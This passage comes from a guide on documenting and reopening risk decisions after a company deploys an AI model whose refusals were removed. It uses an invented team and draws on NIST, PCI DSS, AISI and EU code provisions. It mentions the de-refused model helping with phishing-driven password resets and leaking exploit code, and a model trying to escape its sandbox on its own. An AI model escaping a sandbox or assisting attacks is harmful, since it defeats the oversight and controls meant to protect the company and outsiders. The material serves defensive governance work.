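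This ban does not prevent the team from accepting the risk of the written story, but other law may. The regulation preserves people's remedies under national law for harm to their privacy and dignity, and an employer may also have duties to prevent harassment. The team has little reason to test whether the law allows acceptance. Sending employees only fixed replies has almost no downside and stops most of path E, and if the team accepted the risk, the colleague in the story would bear nearly all the harm.

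## Recording the decision and reopening it

The invented team has now chosen its responses. Unless it writes down the reasons, the next change of model will leave it with ratings that nobody can explain, as this one did. A stranger should be able to check the decision without asking anyone who took part, so the record needs:

- the exact model and configuration, including the system prompt, the prompt template, the tools and a fingerprint of the model's files (a short code that changes if anyone alters them)
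- the safeguards that are absent, with the test results for both configurations and the requests themselves, so that someone can run them again
- each refusal-dependent path, with its old and new assessment
- the response chosen, and the alternatives rejected with the reasons
- the evidence that each mitigation works
- the residual risk, and who would bear it
- the person who accepted that risk, and the source of their authority
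- an expiry date
- the events that reopen the decision.

An operator can't fingerprint a hosted model, so it records the supplier's version name and the model's answers to a fixed set of requests.

### Someone with the authority to accept the risk

In NIST's *Risk Management Framework for Information Systems and Organizations*, written mainly for US federal agencies, a senior manager called the authorising official decides whether a system may run. Only this official can accept the system's risk, and they can't delegate that decision. The official reads the security plans, the assessors' findings and a list of planned repairs, then issues a decision with conditions and, usually, an end date. Assessors who retest a repaired control add the new results without changing the original ones, so a later reader can see what the repair achieved.

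The invented company had no such step. The team added $415,000 a year to the expected losses on paths A to C by installing a new model, without needing a manager's approval.

NIST calls the list of planned repairs a "plan of action and milestones". Each entry gives the task, the resources it needs and its due date. Suppose the company's developers need until the end of March 2027 to make the account service send new passwords only to registered phones. The team enters that change in the plan, and an analyst approves every password reset until the change is made.

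NIST doesn't require the plan, which lists work with deadlines, to include a weakness that the official accepts as residual risk. The weakness stays in the assessment report, and the organisation is supposed to watch for changes in the risk. The invented team would still do better to keep accepted risks in the plan, with the expiry date as the deadline.

### What the lost control was for

The PCI Security Standards Council's *Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard* (2024), or PCI DSS, sets security rules for organisations that handle payment card data. It probably doesn't apply to a phishing assistant, but it has a useful form for replacing one control with another. An organisation may use a "compensating control" if a legitimate, documented constraint prevents it from meeting a requirement as written. According to WithPCI's *Appendix B Compensating Controls*, an unofficial copy of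 the rules, the substitute must match the intent and rigour of the original requirement and provide a similar level of defence. The organisation uses the form, reproduced in WithPCI's *Appendix C Compensating Controls Worksheet*, to record the original control's objective, any added risk from its absence, and how it tested and will maintain the substitute.

The objective is the most useful of these fields for a refusal, because nobody wrote down what the refusal was for at the time. On path A, it was supposed to stop a stranger from getting an employee's password reset. Having an analyst approve resets serves the same purpose and leaves about the same expected loss. Refusal never helped on path D, so the team couldn't have filled in the field, and trying to would have exposed the mistake in the original threat model.

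The constraint is harder to state honestly. The PCI Security Standards Council's *PCI SSC Publishes New Guidance on Compensating Controls and the Customized Approach* describes compensating controls as an option for organisations that cannot meet a requirement. Organisations that choose to meet it differently must use another procedure, which the Council considers suitable only for those with strong risk management. The invented team had a real constraint on malware analysis but none on reported mail, which the hosted model could handle. For path A, the honest entry is that the team preferred to run one model instead of two, and a reviewer may reasonably ask whether that is a good enough reason.

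The Council also bars assessors from judging a control they helped design or implement. In the invented team, the analysts who approve resets therefore shouldn't grade their own test.

### Evidence and assumptions

A safety case can show how well the evidence supports each figure. The AI Security Institute's *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* sets out an argument that an AI system isn't capable enough to add unacceptable cyber risk. It divides the claim into combinations of attacker, method and target, then uses test tasks to represent them. Each test comes with an explanation of why its result is sufficient evidence. The institute finds that this makes disagreements more concrete and shows where the argument might fail for future systems.

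The form also shows which arguments still hold without refusals. If testers found a model incapable of an attack even when it was performing at its best, removing its refusals doesn't change that conclusion. But an argument that relies on safeguards, like the one by Clymer and colleagues, is no longer supported.

For path A, the invented team claims that approval lowers the yearly loss to $18,000. This requires analysts to miss no more than 5% of the malicious resets that pass the permission check. To test the analysts, a colleague from another department plants 200 malicious requests in the queue, and they approve 10. The 95% interval for their miss rate is about 3% to 9%, which puts the loss between roughly $10,000 and $32,000. The real miss rate could be higher, because malicious requests were more common in the test than in ordinary work and probably kept the analysts alert. The claim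 also assumes that the approval screen shows the real tool call and that attackers make about 200 attempts a year.

The evidence for path B is much weaker. The team claims that the network block lowers the chance of exploit code escaping to 0.4%. Testers try 40 times to move a file out of the sandbox and fail each time. Even if those attempts resembled real escapes, the true rate could be as high as 7.5% by the rule of three, and supporting 0.4% would take about 750 failed attempts. The team should therefore record 0.4% as a judgement and note that neither this figure nor the earlier 2% accounts for a model that tries to escape on its own.

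### The completed record for paths A and B

Both entries contain the same model details and list the same absent safeguards: trained refusals, the supplier's default system prompt, classifiers and account monitoring. A real record would give names as well as job titles.

| | Path A: a phishing mail gets a password reset | Path B: exploit code leaves the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Old assessment | Low, no reason given; later estimated at $20,000 a year | "Model declines to write weaponised code"; later estimated at $20,000 a year, plus $40,000 to outsiders |
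| Compliance in matching tests | 5% before, 90% after | 20% before, 95% after |
| New assessment without mitigation | $360,000 a year | $95,000 a year, plus $190,000 to outsiders |
| Response | An analyst approves every reset ($30,000 a year) | Stricter network block ($90,000 a year) |
| Rejected alternative | Send reported mail to the hosted model: relies on refusals again and means running two models | Accept without the block: saves the company $14,000 a year but leaves outsiders worse off |
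| Evidence | 30 of 300 unjustified resets passed the permission check; analysts approved 10 of 200 planted requests | 40 attempts to move files out failed; the escape rate is a judgement |
| Residual risk | $18,000 a year | $19,000 a year, plus $38,000 to outsiders |
| Accepted by | Head of security, who may accept up to $50,000 a year in company losses | Chief executive, because outsiders bear part of the risk |
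| Expires | 31 March 2027 | 31 May 2027 |
| Reopens if | The model, system prompt or reset tool changes; the permission check rejects ten resets in a week; analysts miss over 10% in a later test | The model changes; anyone adds a connection to the sandbox; a sandbox file turns up elsewhere |

One rejected alternative, going back to the hosted model for everything, applies to the whole record. With both mitigations, the new model costs the company $117,000 a year more than the hosted one on paths A to C, so the company should record who judged the extra malware analysis to be worth that much, and on what basis.

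### Choosing what reopens a decision

NIST allows an authorisation without an end date if monitoring is good enough for the authorising official to keep judging the risk. The hypothetical company only recently found out that its account service has a permission check, so its authorisation needs an end date.

Events can also prompt a review before the end date. NIST's examples include new information about threats, changes in the supply chain, significant changes to the system and a change of authorising official. A new official who finds the risk acceptable signs a fresh decision and takes over responsibility for it. The official may instead change the conditions of the old authorisation, but can't extend its end date.

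NIST considers a change "significant" if it is likely to affect security or privacy. A team that considers a new model a routine upgrade won't think the change significant, so it could repeat the original mistake. A trigger such as "the model's fingerprint changes" doesn't depend on anyone's judgement.

If a permission check normally rejects about three resets a week and attacks arrive independently, a trigger of ten rejections in a week would go off by chance less than once in ten years. If attempts tripled, it would go off within four weeks about nine times out of ten. Real phishing comes in bursts, so there would be more false alarms, but a brief review is a small burden compared with a loss that has tripled.

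A team can reopen a decision without repeating all the work. NIST advises organisations to reassess only the controls that a change affects and to reuse earlier results where possible. After a model update, the invented team would rerun its tests for paths A and B but not path C.

### The EU's duty to update a model report

In the EU, a few developers have to follow rules like these. The safety and security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) requires a developer to send the EU's AI Office a Model Report when it puts a model on the market. The developer has to explain why the model's systemic risks, such as help with large-scale cyberattacks, are acceptable, and list the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

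The developer must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has "materially undermined" the justification. If it deliberately changes a model already on the market, it must finish the new risk assessment and the update before releasing the change. In other cases, it must finish them within a reasonable time after learning of the problem. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when the model hasn't changed. Every update includes a log of what changed and why, and the developer normally sends the update to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

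The code's examples of grounds for updating a report don't include a loss of safeguards, but the list isn't exhaustive. It does include material changes in a model's behaviour through further training, and the code elsewhere counts training a model to refuse as a safety mitigation. Whether a loss of refusals requires an update therefore depends on why the developer judged the risk acceptable. The developer would have to update its report if it had relied on the model's refusals, but probably not if it had shown that the model was incapable of the harm even without them. The code also requires a developer to reassess its general safety framework if weaker mitigations are likely to change a model's risks materially.

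The code also treats versions with few or no mitigations as part of the same model, so a report may already cover a version that refuses fewer requests and that the developer supplies to vetted customers.

Ordinary operators have no such duty. Signing the code is voluntary, and the European Commission says in *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that this chapter concerns only the small number of companies behind the most advanced models. The experts who led the drafting assumed about 5 to 15 companies, according to a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Under the non-binding guidelines described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a model takes on a provider's duties only if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

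Removing refusals normally takes far less, so neither the invented company nor the person who altered its model would have to write a Model Report, even if the company counts as the provider of its own AI *system* under other parts of the AI Act. The original developer may have considered such alterations in its report, but it would know nothing about the company's reset tool, so the company has only its own record of that.

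### How records fail

A record that is complete when signed can still fail later, often because one of its assumptions has no owner. The figures for path A assume that the permission check rejects 90% of unjustified resets, but another team runs the account service and might loosen the check after complaints from locked-out employees. The warning signs are that nobody can say who would notice if the assumption became false, or that it was last tested before the latest change to the service. Each assumption needs a named owner and a test date.

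Temporary exceptions can also become permanent. If the account-service change slips from March to June, the head of security may extend the approval, then do so again in the summer. A second extension for the same reason, without new test results, is a sign that this is happening. An expiry date works better if it triggers an action. For instance, ordinary code could switch off the assistant's reset tool on 1 April unless someone has signed a new decision.

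Sometimes a warning reaches someone, but not the person who accepted the risk, as happened at OpenAI before the July 2026 intrusion. In the invented company, an on-call analyst might see twelve rejected resets in a week, block the senders and close the tickets. The analyst has handled the emails correctly, but the head of security doesn't learn that the estimate of 200 attempts a year may be wrong. A reviewer can find such cases by comparing the closed alerts with the record and looking for triggers that nobody followed up. Automatically sending these alerts to the person who accepted the risk would prevent most such cases.

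The last failure is reusing an approval for a different deployment. Another department copies the unrestricted model to answer suppliers' emails and cites the security team's approval, although its copy can change payment details and no analyst checks what it does. NIST allows one authorisation package to cover many copies of a system, but only if they are identical in respects such as software, information and controls. Even then, the official responsible for each site has to accept the risk of using the system there.

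Two systems that cite the same approval are an obvious sign of reuse. The company can also search its machines for the model's fingerprint and compare the results with the record. A compressed or retrained copy has a different fingerprint, so the search should include download logs and a list of which model each application calls.
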